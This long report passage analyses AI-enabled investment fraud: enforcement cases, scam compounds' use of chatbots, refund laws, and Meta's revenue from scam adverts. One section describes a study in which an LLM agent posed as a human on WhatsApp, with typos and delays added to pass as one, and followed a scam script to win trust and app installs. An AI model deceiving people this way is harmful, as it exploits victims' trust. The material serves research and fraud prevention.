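The FBI's figures could also be too high as a measure of AI-enabled fraud. The FBI counts any complaint that mentions AI, including complaints about platforms that merely claim to have an AI trading robot. Some victims must also be guessing that AI was used, because they cannot tell a deepfake from ordinary video editing or a good impersonator. A third of British adults believe they saw an AI-made investment promotion in the past year, according to the FCA (2026).

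Of the more than $8 billion in reported investment fraud losses, $632 million was linked to AI. The gap could exist because many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, or because most investment fraud still uses no AI. The FBI treats the gap as proof of the first explanation, but the complaints don't provide enough evidence to tell which is right.

The American complaints that mention AI report average losses of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for other investment complaints. AI may make fraud more profitable, or platforms with an AI theme may attract people with more to invest. People who lose a great deal may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. Victims aged 60 and over account for about the same share of losses in complaints that mention AI (39%) as in all complaints (37%).

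The FBI did not count AI complaints this way before 2025, so there are no American trend data yet. Britain's fivefold rise started from only 193 reports, and a new reporting service replaced the old one partway through the second year. Reports of all investment fraud rose 31% in 2025, so growth in reporting alone would not explain the fivefold rise. But reports mentioning AI may have grown faster than frauds that used it.

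### Cryptoaiml and other false claims about AI

The Cryptoaiml case would count as AI-related fraud, although AI may have played no part in it. On 29 September 2026 the SEC sued Cryptoaiml Ltd. and Cryptoaiml Capital Foundation, alleging that they took about $12.5 million from more than 300 American investors between August 2024 and March 2025. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the allegations, which no court has yet tested.

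The operators ran a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community". One of them posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, using biographical details from the firm's website. An "assistant" claimed to be a Harvard graduate from Miami. In another group, someone posed as an adviser connected with Raymond James, a well-known brokerage. The real people and firms were not involved.

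Members were told that the group's AI trading signals were 98% accurate and that Citadel would bear up to 90% of their risk. Some sold shares or drew on retirement accounts to take part. Their balances grew on screen, but the SEC says no trading took place. When they tried to withdraw, the operators told them their accounts were frozen and demanded more money to unlock them.

Within 14 days of incorporating, the operators had registered with the Treasury's financial crimes agency as a money services business and filed a Form D with the SEC. A Form D is a notice that a company is selling securities under an exemption from registration, and filing one does not mean that the SEC approves. Cryptoaiml nevertheless told investors that the SEC had certified the platform. The form named an executive, James Peat, who does not appear to exist, and carried a forged notarisation.

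About 96% of the money moved as cryptocurrency, through four main wallets and then out of the country. The average loss was around $40,000. The SEC's allegations, as Romero reports them, involve no deepfakes, cloned voices or AI-written messages.

Nathan Fuller's alleged fraud was almost the same size, but it had a known defendant. The SEC sued him in May 2026 over a $12.3 million scheme that supposedly used AI robots to profit from small price differences between crypto markets. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) reports that he allegedly guaranteed profits of more than 100% in as little as 21 days and said that federal deposit insurance protected the money. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2026), the scheme ran from at least October 2022 to mid-2024, so even with a known defendant, the SEC took nearly two years after it ended to sue.

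Registered firms can make false AI claims too. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had told clients that its investment models learned from their personal data, but it had not built that capability. Both firms were real businesses with something to lose, so a fine could work. A court can order Cryptoaiml to pay far more, but it seems unlikely that anyone will collect the money.

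An AI company can lie to investors about things other than AI. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes a settled case against an AI start-up and its founder over projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, which are the usual subjects of false pitches to investors.

### The first cases, and who has been caught

On 19 April 2023, a day after publishing an alert on AI investment scams, California's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), ordered five schemes to stop selling investments in supposed AI crypto trading. One of them, Maxpread Technologies, presented an AI-generated avatar reciting a script as its chief executive, according to the DFPI (2023). Another, Harvest Keeper, hired an actor to play its chief executive. The avatar served the same purpose as the actor and was presumably cheaper.

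| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Quantum AI deepfake adverts, the earliest well-documented campaign | From 2022 |
| California's alert on AI investment scams | 18 April 2023 |
| California's order against Maxpread, which used an AI avatar | 19 April 2023 |
| SEC creates its Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit | February 2025 |
| SEC sues Morocoin and others, alleging deepfake adverts | December 2025 |
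| British rules on paid scam adverts | 2027 at the earliest |

The first alert came 4 to 16 months after the adverts began, depending on when in 2022 they started, and the first case followed a day later. In May 2023 several states acted together against TruthGPT Coin, whose promoters claimed that it ran on AI and that Elon Musk endorsed it, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2023). The SEC did not sue over a scheme that used deepfake adverts until late 2025. State regulators had also acted first against BitConnect.

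None of these cases depends on AI-made content. California could have stopped Maxpread for its false profit claims and unapproved securities without mentioning the avatar, and the SEC's 29-page complaint against Morocoin mentions the deepfakes in only one sentence. Lying to investors is illegal whatever tool the liar uses, so regulators could act without a new law, whereas they arguably needed one for some crypto tokens. This may also be why there appears to be no American or British rule specifically on deepfake investment adverts yet. The closest British measure, the Online Safety Act's rules on paid scam adverts, covers scams of all kinds, and Cavaglieri reported that it was unlikely to apply before 2027.

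Regulators have had much more trouble finding the operators. The SEC's suits over Morocoin, Cryptoaiml and the false adviser filings name 47 companies and no people. One of the Morocoin defendants, AI Investment Education Foundation, had already faced a separate suit over its own false filing. The SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) reports that it lost that case by default, meaning it did not contest it. The SEC's *NanoBit Limited, et al* (2026) reports another default judgment, against four companies and two individuals, over a fake crypto platform. California's DFPI (2023) record on Maxpread names a man alongside the company but lists no action after the original order.

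In October 2025 European police arrested nine people in Cyprus, Germany and Spain over a network that had laundered more than €700 million from fake crypto platforms, according to Digital Watch's *€700 million crypto fraud network spanning Europe broken up*. In November police searched premises in Belgium, Bulgaria, Germany and Israel, this time targeting the affiliate marketers, outside companies that run adverts and supply the contact details of people who respond. Albanian Daily News' *International Takedown of Cryptocurrency Fraud Network Laundering over EUR 700 Million* describes these details as crucial to the fraud, much as lists of names were to the boiler rooms.

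The marketers are a promising target because a few of them may supply many platforms, and because they have to deal with advertising companies that keep records. Registrations also leave records. The SEC found that one person in Beijing had paid to register three of the four Morocoin clubs, but its complaint does not name that person as a defendant.

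## Chat agents and romance baiting

Deepfake adverts mostly collect names and phone numbers, and people then do the persuading. In romance baiting this takes weeks of daily messages, and criminal groups in Southeast Asia have built an industry to supply the labour. Little Red Podcast's *The Pig Butcher's Payroll* puts the workforce at 300,000. Many of these workers are victims too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside a Romance Scam Compound* (2025) reports that gangs trick people into the work through the same social media platforms they later use to find targets. Managers then hold them in guarded compounds with offices and dormitories, whereas Stratton Oakmont's salesmen, who also worked from scripts, could resign.

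Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write romance-baiting messages. If the models replace the workers who write them now, the part of the industry that is easiest for police to find will disappear.

### Hook, line and sinker

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, and with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The study recruited participants through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and included only those who were physically safe, so the sample leans towards people who had got out of the scam operations.

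| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | A worker messages strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drops those with little money or interest | Low-level workers |
| Line | The worker plays an attractive, wealthy character for weeks or months and gradually brings up investing | Low-level workers |
| Sinker | A specialist moves the victim to a fake trading platform, often allows a small withdrawal, then presses for larger deposits and invents fees | Senior staff |

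The 87% figure for staff who handle the early conversations comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 people. Former captives sketched its floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers. The other 13%, about 39 people, handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technology. Other divisions may split their staff differently, but 127 of the 145 insiders described the same kind of handover from one stage to the next.

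Most other inputs are cheap. A Chinese person held in Cambodia had heard that a copy of a trading platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on the shopping site Taobao. Social media profiles set up with other people's identity documents cost $70 to $100. Financial records described in Reuters' *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (2026) also show compound tenants paying several thousand dollars a month in rent.

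Because the Line stage takes so much time, workers screen targets early. They have to learn a target's name, age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, and the team then decides whether to continue. The Nigerian scammers Herley describes saved labour in a similar way, by telling a story that drove doubters off.

Managers enforce the pace with threats and violence. Fortune (2025) reports working days of 12 to 16 hours. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to Myanmar, told the Associated Press (*Four days to make victims fall in love*, 2026) that he had four days to make each target fall in love with "Ella", a 28-year-old from Singapore. Supervisors carrying electric batons walked between the desks.

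### AI inside the compounds

The interviewers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they spoke to from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers asked it to make rough drafts sound like an upper-class professional, translate messages, and write replies to messages they pasted in from victims. Managers, fearing surveillance by the Chinese government, told them to avoid Chinese models. Operators used face-swapping software for the rare video call. A minority of the insiders described trials in which one person used AI to answer several victims at the same time.

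Software companies have since packaged these functions for sale. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. KT Smart Translation covers more than 100 languages and includes a chatbot that helps workers stay in character. Given information about a profession, the chatbot suggests replies that someone in that job might give. The 007TG suite could generate automatic replies across 15 messaging and social media platforms. It also included a program that took random screenshots of workers' computers and wrote reports on their behaviour.

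Koorimannil used this kind of software. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

AI companies see a small part of this activity. OpenAI described a romance-baiting group that used its models to write comments on targets' social media posts, mostly about golf and often ending in a question. The group apparently also used the models for the private messages that followed.

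None of the insiders in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* knew of a gang that had automated the whole Line stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. They also said managers trusted only their best people with the Sinker stage, where one clumsy message could waste weeks of work.

### A week with two strangers

The same researchers tested whether software could do the Line stage well. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI agent. Of the 32 who started, 22 finished.

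The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. An ordinary chatbot would have been easy to spot because it answers at once in long, tidy paragraphs and never starts a conversation. The researchers therefore added software that split replies into short messages, inserted typing errors, waited minutes before answering and sent a new message after a silence. Each night the software summarised the day's chat so that the agent could refer to it later. The agent followed a plan based on scammers' manuals. On day four it claimed to be ill, on day five it mentioned helping a friend with an app, and on day seven it asked the volunteer to install that app.

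The human partners came from the university, had received six hours of training, and followed a similar plan. They also asked the volunteers to install an app on the last day.

Volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner. If they had trusted both equally, a gap at least this large in the combined trust score would appear by chance about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest on emotional trust and the feeling of connection, but it was too small to rule out chance on whether the partner seemed reliable. When asked, 46% of volunteers installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's.

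The compliance rates of 46% and 18% represent about ten and four of the 22 volunteers. Depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests, a standard test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle game. The finding on compliance is therefore weaker than the finding on trust.

Neither finding measures fraud. The researchers had asked the volunteers to keep chatting, whereas most strangers who receive a "wrong number" message can ignore it. The app was harmless, and nobody had to hand over money. A week is also short for a scheme that can last months, although the Line stage only has to last until a specialist takes over.

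The human partners may have been easier to outperform than real scammers, who have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. The human partners were probably also less attentive than the AI. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener. A scam worker with 100 chats open would struggle to match that attention, so the AI's advantage could carry over to real scams. Stronger models have also replaced the ones tested.

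After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, because volunteers who had suspected something had mostly accepted the agent's excuses. Commercial safety filters are little help, because the early chats look like ordinary friendship.

### Raising money for a real charity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on money, from a much larger set of experiments comparing AI models with several groups of skilled people. In one experiment, participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity.

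Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who chatted with the AI gave 21.3p more and those who chatted with a fundraiser gave 6.6p more. The AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to donate than the fundraisers did, and its donors gave about 13p more each. It therefore raised both *p* and *L* in the break-even formula.

The participants gave a famous charity at most £1 from a bonus they had just received, whereas a romance-baiting victim sends savings to an unknown website. When participants were offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no remaining effect from either the AI or the fundraisers. That result matters less for fraud, because the operator talks to the victim every day until the money arrives.

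Part of the AI's advantage may also disappear when it has to pass for a person. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. The agent in the WhatsApp study aimed for messages of 10 to 30 words, which also left little room for facts. Nobody has repeated the donation experiment with those limits.

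Fraudsters don't need AI to be better than a person, though. The slowed-down AI still matched coached debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Few trafficked workers typing in a foreign language could do that. The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a partner had lied had almost no connection with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

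### When software costs less than a captive

Romance baiting needs a fuller version of the break-even formula, because some costs arise only when a victim pays. The chance of a victim (*p*) and the loss (*L*) work as before, but *c* is now the cost of one complete Hook and Line conversation. Let *s* be the cost of the specialist who handles the Sinker stage, and *f* the share of the money that launderers keep. The expected profit per conversation is

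*p*[(1 − *f*)*L* − *s*] − *c*

and the smallest loss worth pursuing is

*L* = (*c*/*p* + *s*) / (1 − *f*).

Only one input has a direct source, which is Koorimannil's 100 chats per shift. The rest are assumptions:

- a worker costs the gang $30 a day for food, housing, guards and recruitment;
- a conversation lasts 30 days, and one in 500 produces a victim;
- a specialist costs $500 per victim, and launderers keep 20%;
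- an AI agent sends 40 replies a day, and has to read 5,000 tokens before each one. Tokens are the fragments of words by which AI companies charge.

A worker's conversation then costs 30 cents a day, or $9 over a month. The AI reads 6 million tokens in that month, which costs $18 at $3 per million.

| | Trafficked worker | AI at $3 per million tokens | AI at 30 cents per million | AI at no cost |
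|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one conversation | $9 | $18 | $1.80 | $0 |
| Cost of the 500 conversations behind each victim | $4,500 | $9,000 | $900 | $0 |
| Smallest loss worth pursuing | $6,250 | $11,875 | $1,750 | $625 |

At the higher price the worker is cheaper, as the insiders said in 2024 and 2025. If the price falls to a tenth, the AI is much cheaper. The result depends on how many chats a worker can handle at once, and most of Koorimannil's 100 were probably brief. A worker who can keep only 20 long conversations going costs $45 per conversation, and the AI is already cheaper at $3.

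The cost gap was already small at the Hook stage. At $30 a day, Koorimannil's 50,000 targets cost just under two cents each, and he reached them with AI-assisted software. The AI sellers in Squire's furniture experiment cost 1.5 cents per conversation.

Saving on wages would add little to the profit from a victim who loses a large sum. Complaints to the FBI show an average loss of about $117,000 for investment fraud that did not involve AI, so labour at $4,500 per victim would cost about 4% of that. The true share is probably higher, since people with large losses may be more likely to complain. The bigger change would be in whom the gangs pursue. On these assumptions, someone with $3,000 to lose is not worth a month of a worker's time but is worth a month of an AI agent's. Gangs could also hold more conversations without finding and guarding more people.

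If conversations are free, the only costs left in the formula are the specialist and the launderers, and *p* no longer affects whether a target is worth pursuing.

### Raids, sanctions and new compounds

Police and armies can find a compound because it is large. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes a visit to a site at O'Smach, Cambodia, that covered about 197 acres and held some 10,000 workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* identified over 500 suspected sites in four countries, partly from public sources. Compounds also have landlords, and Reuters' *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* (2026) found that a gambling group controlled by a powerful Cambodian businessman had owned one compound.

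In October 2025 the US and Britain imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. US prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, and sought forfeiture of about $15 billion in bitcoin. Cambodia extradited him to China, which C4ADS called a sign of preliminary progress.

Sanctions make it illegal for American companies to deal with the people they name, but they do not automatically cut a compound off from American services. The Associated Press analysed more than 200,000 internet connections from four compounds in Myanmar linked to organisations under US sanctions. One in five went through a US-registered company. The reporters found no evidence that the companies had broken the law.

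That same month, Myanmar's army entered KK Park, one of the best-known compounds on the Thai border, and announced that it had shut the site down. Civil society groups later questioned whether the shutdown was complete. By June 2026, satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar, according to the Associated Press. Between March and May, devices at 13 or more of them connected through Starlink, a satellite internet service that does not need local cables. The timing and the similar business are good evidence of displacement, though satellite images cannot show whether the same gangs moved.

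Cambodia reports the largest crackdown. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives official totals for July 2025 to October 2026, including 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention, 18 revoked casino licences and more than $300 million frozen in bank accounts. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* cites an estimate that criminals laundered over $75 billion through scam-linked crypto accounts in four years. The frozen sum is about 0.4% of that, though the estimate covers far more than Cambodia.

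Outsiders have little means of checking how much of Cambodia's scam industry is left. In late August 2026 the government said it had shut more than 700 compounds, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026), and that the country no longer hosted any compounds for international online scams (ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026)). Two months later its total was 972 locations. Either the police found more than 200 further sites after the government said none remained, or the later count includes smaller places. Cambodia had not published a full list of the raided sites, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026).

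Cambodia had also arrested hardly any of the powerful people whom the US had linked to the scams, according to The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026). Repatriating 23,760 foreigners frees those whom the gangs held captive, but workers are the easiest part of the operation to replace. None of the official figures measures whether victims abroad lost less money.

### What is left to raid

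A gang that automated the Hook and Line stages could operate without most of its building. The 300-person division in Myanmar would shrink to about 39 people, few enough to work from a house or from several countries. Satellite images and unpaid rent would no longer reveal the gang. American boiler rooms dispersed similarly in the 1990s, when many of their telemarketers began working from home.

Investigators would also lose their informants, because much of what outsiders know about the industry comes from people who escaped, such as the former captives who drew the floor plans and Koorimannil, who smuggled out his records. Fewer captives would still be a great gain.

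Raids may speed up this change. If they doubled the cost of keeping a worker to $60 a day, a conversation in the example above would cost $18, the same as with AI at the higher price. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* predicts that pressure on the compounds will push the gangs in the same direction. This would be displacement to a different method of committing the same fraud.

The companies that supply the software can also be targets, however. 007TG and its affiliates closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers, but the real reason is uncertain. Transactions on a Telegram marketplace for the scam industry had nearly stopped at about the same time, and some of 007TG's old web pages began redirecting visitors to another tool, whose website Chinese authorities had seized. AI companies can also close accounts, but one program in the suite could switch between more than 20 models and suppliers,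 so losing one would have been a small setback. C4ADS notes that the legal liability of companies that make such tools is unclear.

Handling the money is harder to automate. Someone still has to take over at the Sinker stage, run the fake platform and move the deposits through a chain of accounts, and insiders said their bosses would not trust software with those jobs. Investigators can also use payments to identify the tools' customers. At the request of the Associated Press, the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs traced the crypto payments of scammers who had bought the AI software and found that the scammers had taken in tens of millions of dollars.

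## Making banks, platforms and telephone companies responsible

A boiler room in the 1980s needed a broker's licence, which NASD could revoke to close the firm. The operators of a fake trading platform have no licence, and they usually work abroad under false names. But they still need adverts to reach people, a message service to talk to them, and a bank or crypto exchange to receive the money. The companies that supply these have offices, revenue and regulators. In the 1990s the SEC pressed clearing brokers to take responsibility for the small firms they served. The newer laws also cover companies that play no part in selling investments.

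Of the four main measures, only the British refund rule was fully in force by early December 2026.

| Measure | Duty | Cost of failure | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK refund rule | Banks refund customers whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer | Up to £85,000 a claim, shared by two banks | 7 October 2024 |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, telephone companies and digital platforms prevent, detect and disrupt scams | Up to A$50 million per contravention, plus damages | Most duties on 31 March 2027 |
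| EU Payment Services Regulation | Banks refund victims of bank impersonation, and platforms repay banks for scam content they knew about | The amount refunded | Probably late 2028 |
| UK Online Safety Act, advert duties | The largest platforms and search engines keep out fraudulent paid adverts | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 2027 at the earliest |

### Britain's refund rule

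British banks already had to refund payments that a thief made without the customer's permission. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the fraudster persuades the customer to make the transfer, and until 2024 refunds for these scams depended on a voluntary code. Firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, and other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule that replaced the code, commissioned the evaluation.

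Under the rule, a customer who reports a scam normally gets the money back from her own bank within five business days. Her bank then recovers half from the bank that received the money, which generally would have paid nothing before the rule. Banks may deduct up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000. They can refuse to refund a customer who ignored a relevant warning or did not report the scam promptly, unless she was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect herself.

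The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless somebody else controlled the receiving account. Fake trading platforms often take money by these routes. The callers who cheated Karen, the former police officer from Belfast, had her open an account at a genuine crypto exchange. If her £2,000 went through it, the rule probably did not oblige her bank to refund her. The £85,000 cap matters more for investment fraud than for most scams. More than 99% of eligible claims fall below it, but the man who lost £162,000 to a fake BBC story could have recovered little more than half under the rule.

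Frontier Economics compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023 and found that, after adjusting for seasonal swings, the value of scam transfers was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Every bank came under the rule on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that the rule mattered is that the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain falls that large. Banks also said the rule had led them to hold more payments and monitor incoming money more closely, or to do so sooner.

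The 21% figure is weak evidence about investment fraud, however, because Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to compare like with like. Investment victims may believe for much longer that their money is growing. In 594 cases that the claims firm Refundee took on, victims may have taken up to 18 months on average to report the fraud, past the rule's 13-month deadline for claims. People who hire a claims firm may report later than most, but many investment victims probably miss the deadline.

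UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, counts scams by the date the bank closed the claim, and on that measure they rose 19% in 2025. The two sources broadly agreed when Frontier grouped its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, so the dispute is mostly about investment fraud. The 2025 investment claims could be old scams coming to light or new ones that the rule failed to prevent. This matters because investment scams made up only 4% of cases but 25% of the money lost, according to Plenitude Consulting's summary of the regulator's data.

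The refund figures also depend on which claims they count. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) says that victims recovered 88% of their losses, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. That percentage excludes claims that banks judged ineligible, and nearly a third of the 438,300 claims were outside the rule's scope. Counting all the scams in its data, Frontier found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, although differences in record-keeping explain some of the gap.

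### Cost, careless customers and displacement

Banks object that the rule is expensive. Frontier Economics found that total refunds did not change, because banks paid a larger share of a smaller sum. Fraud controls, claims handling and reporting cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, but the £73 million reduction in fraud exceeded these costs by £17 million to £29 million. At most firms, refund costs either fell, or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. At one firm they rose by 2.6% of revenue, which would be hard for a small company to absorb.

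So far there is little sign that people become less careful because they expect a refund. Banks rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care and 0.5% by value because the customer had invented the scam. In a January 2025 survey only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed, so most could not have been relying on it. But banks told Frontier that carelessness was hard to prove, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could show. One firm rejected over a quarter of its cases for lack of care while others rejected none, so a victim's chance of a refund depends partly on her bank.

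EU courts have faced the same question over payments the customer did not authorise. A Polish woman typed her banking details into a copy of her bank's website, and a thief took about €700. Her bank called this gross negligence and refused to refund her. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 15 October that the bank had to refund her at once and could then try to recover the money by proving its case against her (*Payment services*, 2026). The bank therefore goes without the money during the dispute, but the ruling does not help victims of investment fraud, who authorise their own payments.

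Tighter controls can also block honest payments. Frontier found more friction, mainly for crypto and international payments and for customers who seemed vulnerable or whose accounts might belong to criminals. It found no clear sign that people were making fewer transfers, but it had no count of the genuine payments that banks wrongly stopped. In the EU, banks will have to share data about suspected fraud. Under the text agreed by the European Parliament (2026), they should not close a customer's account based on that data without a detailed investigation.

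The evidence of displacement is stronger. Losses from scam payments sent abroad, which the rule does not cover, were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023 and then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. Most of the people Frontier interviewed believed that fraudsters were adapting. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, it offset more than half of the £73 million gain. After adding £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, Frontier estimated the rule's net effect at between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rule was worthwhile because fraud would probably have grown without it, partly due to AI.

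Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose even more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. They had been rising since spring 2023, well before the rule, and the growth of crypto explains some of the increase. Frontier's main figures already include most of these payments, so the £73 million fall is net of much of the increase.

### Australia and the question of fault

British banks must refund victims even if the banks did nothing wrong. Under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, compensation depends largely on whether a company failed in its duties. Refunding everyone is simpler for victims and gives banks a reason to try anything that might prevent fraud, but it also makes them pay for frauds that began on somebody else's website, as UK Finance complains. A fault-based test can cover several industries at once, though companies may then concentrate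 on proving that they followed the required steps.

The Australian duties apply to banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. AFIA's *Parliament passes Scams Prevention Framework* gives examples of what the government intended. Social media companies might have to verify their advertisers, banks to confirm the identity of the person being paid, and telephone companies to detect and disrupt scam numbers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that several regulators can enforce the duties and that victims can sue for damages. The draft rules also propose automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, which would speed up small claims but do little for people who lose their savings.

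The timetable has slipped since November 2025, when the government planned to regulate these industries by mid-2026, according to the Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025). The formal designation took effect on 23 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and companies had to join the free complaints service by 1 September. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* says that most duties start on 31 March 2027 and the rest by the end of that year, so there are no results yet. ASIC already has some power under existing law, and won a penalty of A$35 million against a bank for failing to prevent scams, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

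The framework also leaves out some industries that fraudsters might move to. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* points out that the draft published in November 2025 omitted dating apps and online marketplaces, although a dating app is an obvious place to start romance baiting. Crypto exchanges are not among the first industries covered either. DECA (2026), which represents crypto businesses, argues that the codes suit banks that hold ordinary money and that the government should not extend them without separate consultation and a cost-benefit study. The request for rules that fit the technology is reasonable, but exchanges received most of the payments to giveaway scams that Liu and colleagues traced, and the British figures suggest that fraud grows where refunds are unavailable.

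### Europe's limited liability for platforms

The EU's new regulation makes platforms pay some of the cost of fraud. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted it by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote was due on 14 December. The rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force (Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

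Customers will have a right to a full refund if a fraudster contacts them while posing as their own bank. The bank will have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it will have to prove any claim that the customer was grossly negligent. This right does not cover people who pay a fake investment adviser, but they may be able to get a full refund if they can show that the bank failed in its duty to monitor transactions for fraud.

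The limit on bank refunds also limits what platforms pay. If a platform leaves a fraudulent advert online after learning about it, and a customer loses money as a result, the bank can claim from the platform whatever the regulation makes it refund to the customer. For investment fraud the bank will usually owe no refund, so it will have nothing to claim. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* quotes the lead negotiator, René Repasi, calling the platform provision a win. In *Win for consumers with new bank liability*, the Greens/EFA group complained that platforms would escape liability for most of the scams on social media, and for investment fraud it has the better argument.

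The regulation does not oblige platforms to search for illegal content, so a platform that looks less carefully may learn of fewer scams it would have to pay for. Another duty offsets this, since platforms will have to check that financial advertisers are authorised before running their adverts, according to *More protection when making payments*, published by the European consumer organisation BEUC. This check addresses fake trading platforms more directly, but fraudsters already quote the licence numbers of real firms and hijack verified accounts. Matching a name and number to the register will not be enough unless the platform also contacts the firm.

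Some of the rules for banks resemble the old cold call rule. When a customer raises a payment limit by phone or in an app, the higher limit will normally take effect only after four hours, so a fraudster talking her through the change would have to keep her convinced for that long. The delay may matter little to romance baiters, who spend weeks on a victim.

### What Meta earns from scam adverts

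In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Late in 2024 Meta had projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It had also estimated that its platforms showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95% likelihood of fraud, and it charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold.

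Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts, but it did not supply a corrected figure. It also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall could mean fewer scams, but people do not report adverts that fool them.

Meta said the higher prices were meant to discourage suspicious advertisers, but their effect depends on how profitable the fraud is. If each victim lost the average amount, the fake Starmer adverts needed only about one victim in half a million viewers to cover their cost. Doubling the price would raise that to one in 250,000. The increase would drive out the least profitable frauds and leave the ones that take the most from each victim, and Meta would earn more from those that remain.

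The documents also showed that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the scam adverts that carried the greatest legal risk, including those impersonating public figures. It expected fines of no more than $1 billion. If those numbers are roughly right, fines alone gave Meta little reason to remove more adverts, though scams could also drive away users and honest advertisers.

American state officials have mostly relied on warnings. In 2026 the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New York and New Hampshire warned of a surge in investment scams that used celebrity deepfakes on Meta's platforms, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Social Media Investment Scams in the US*, but the warnings do not oblige Meta to act.

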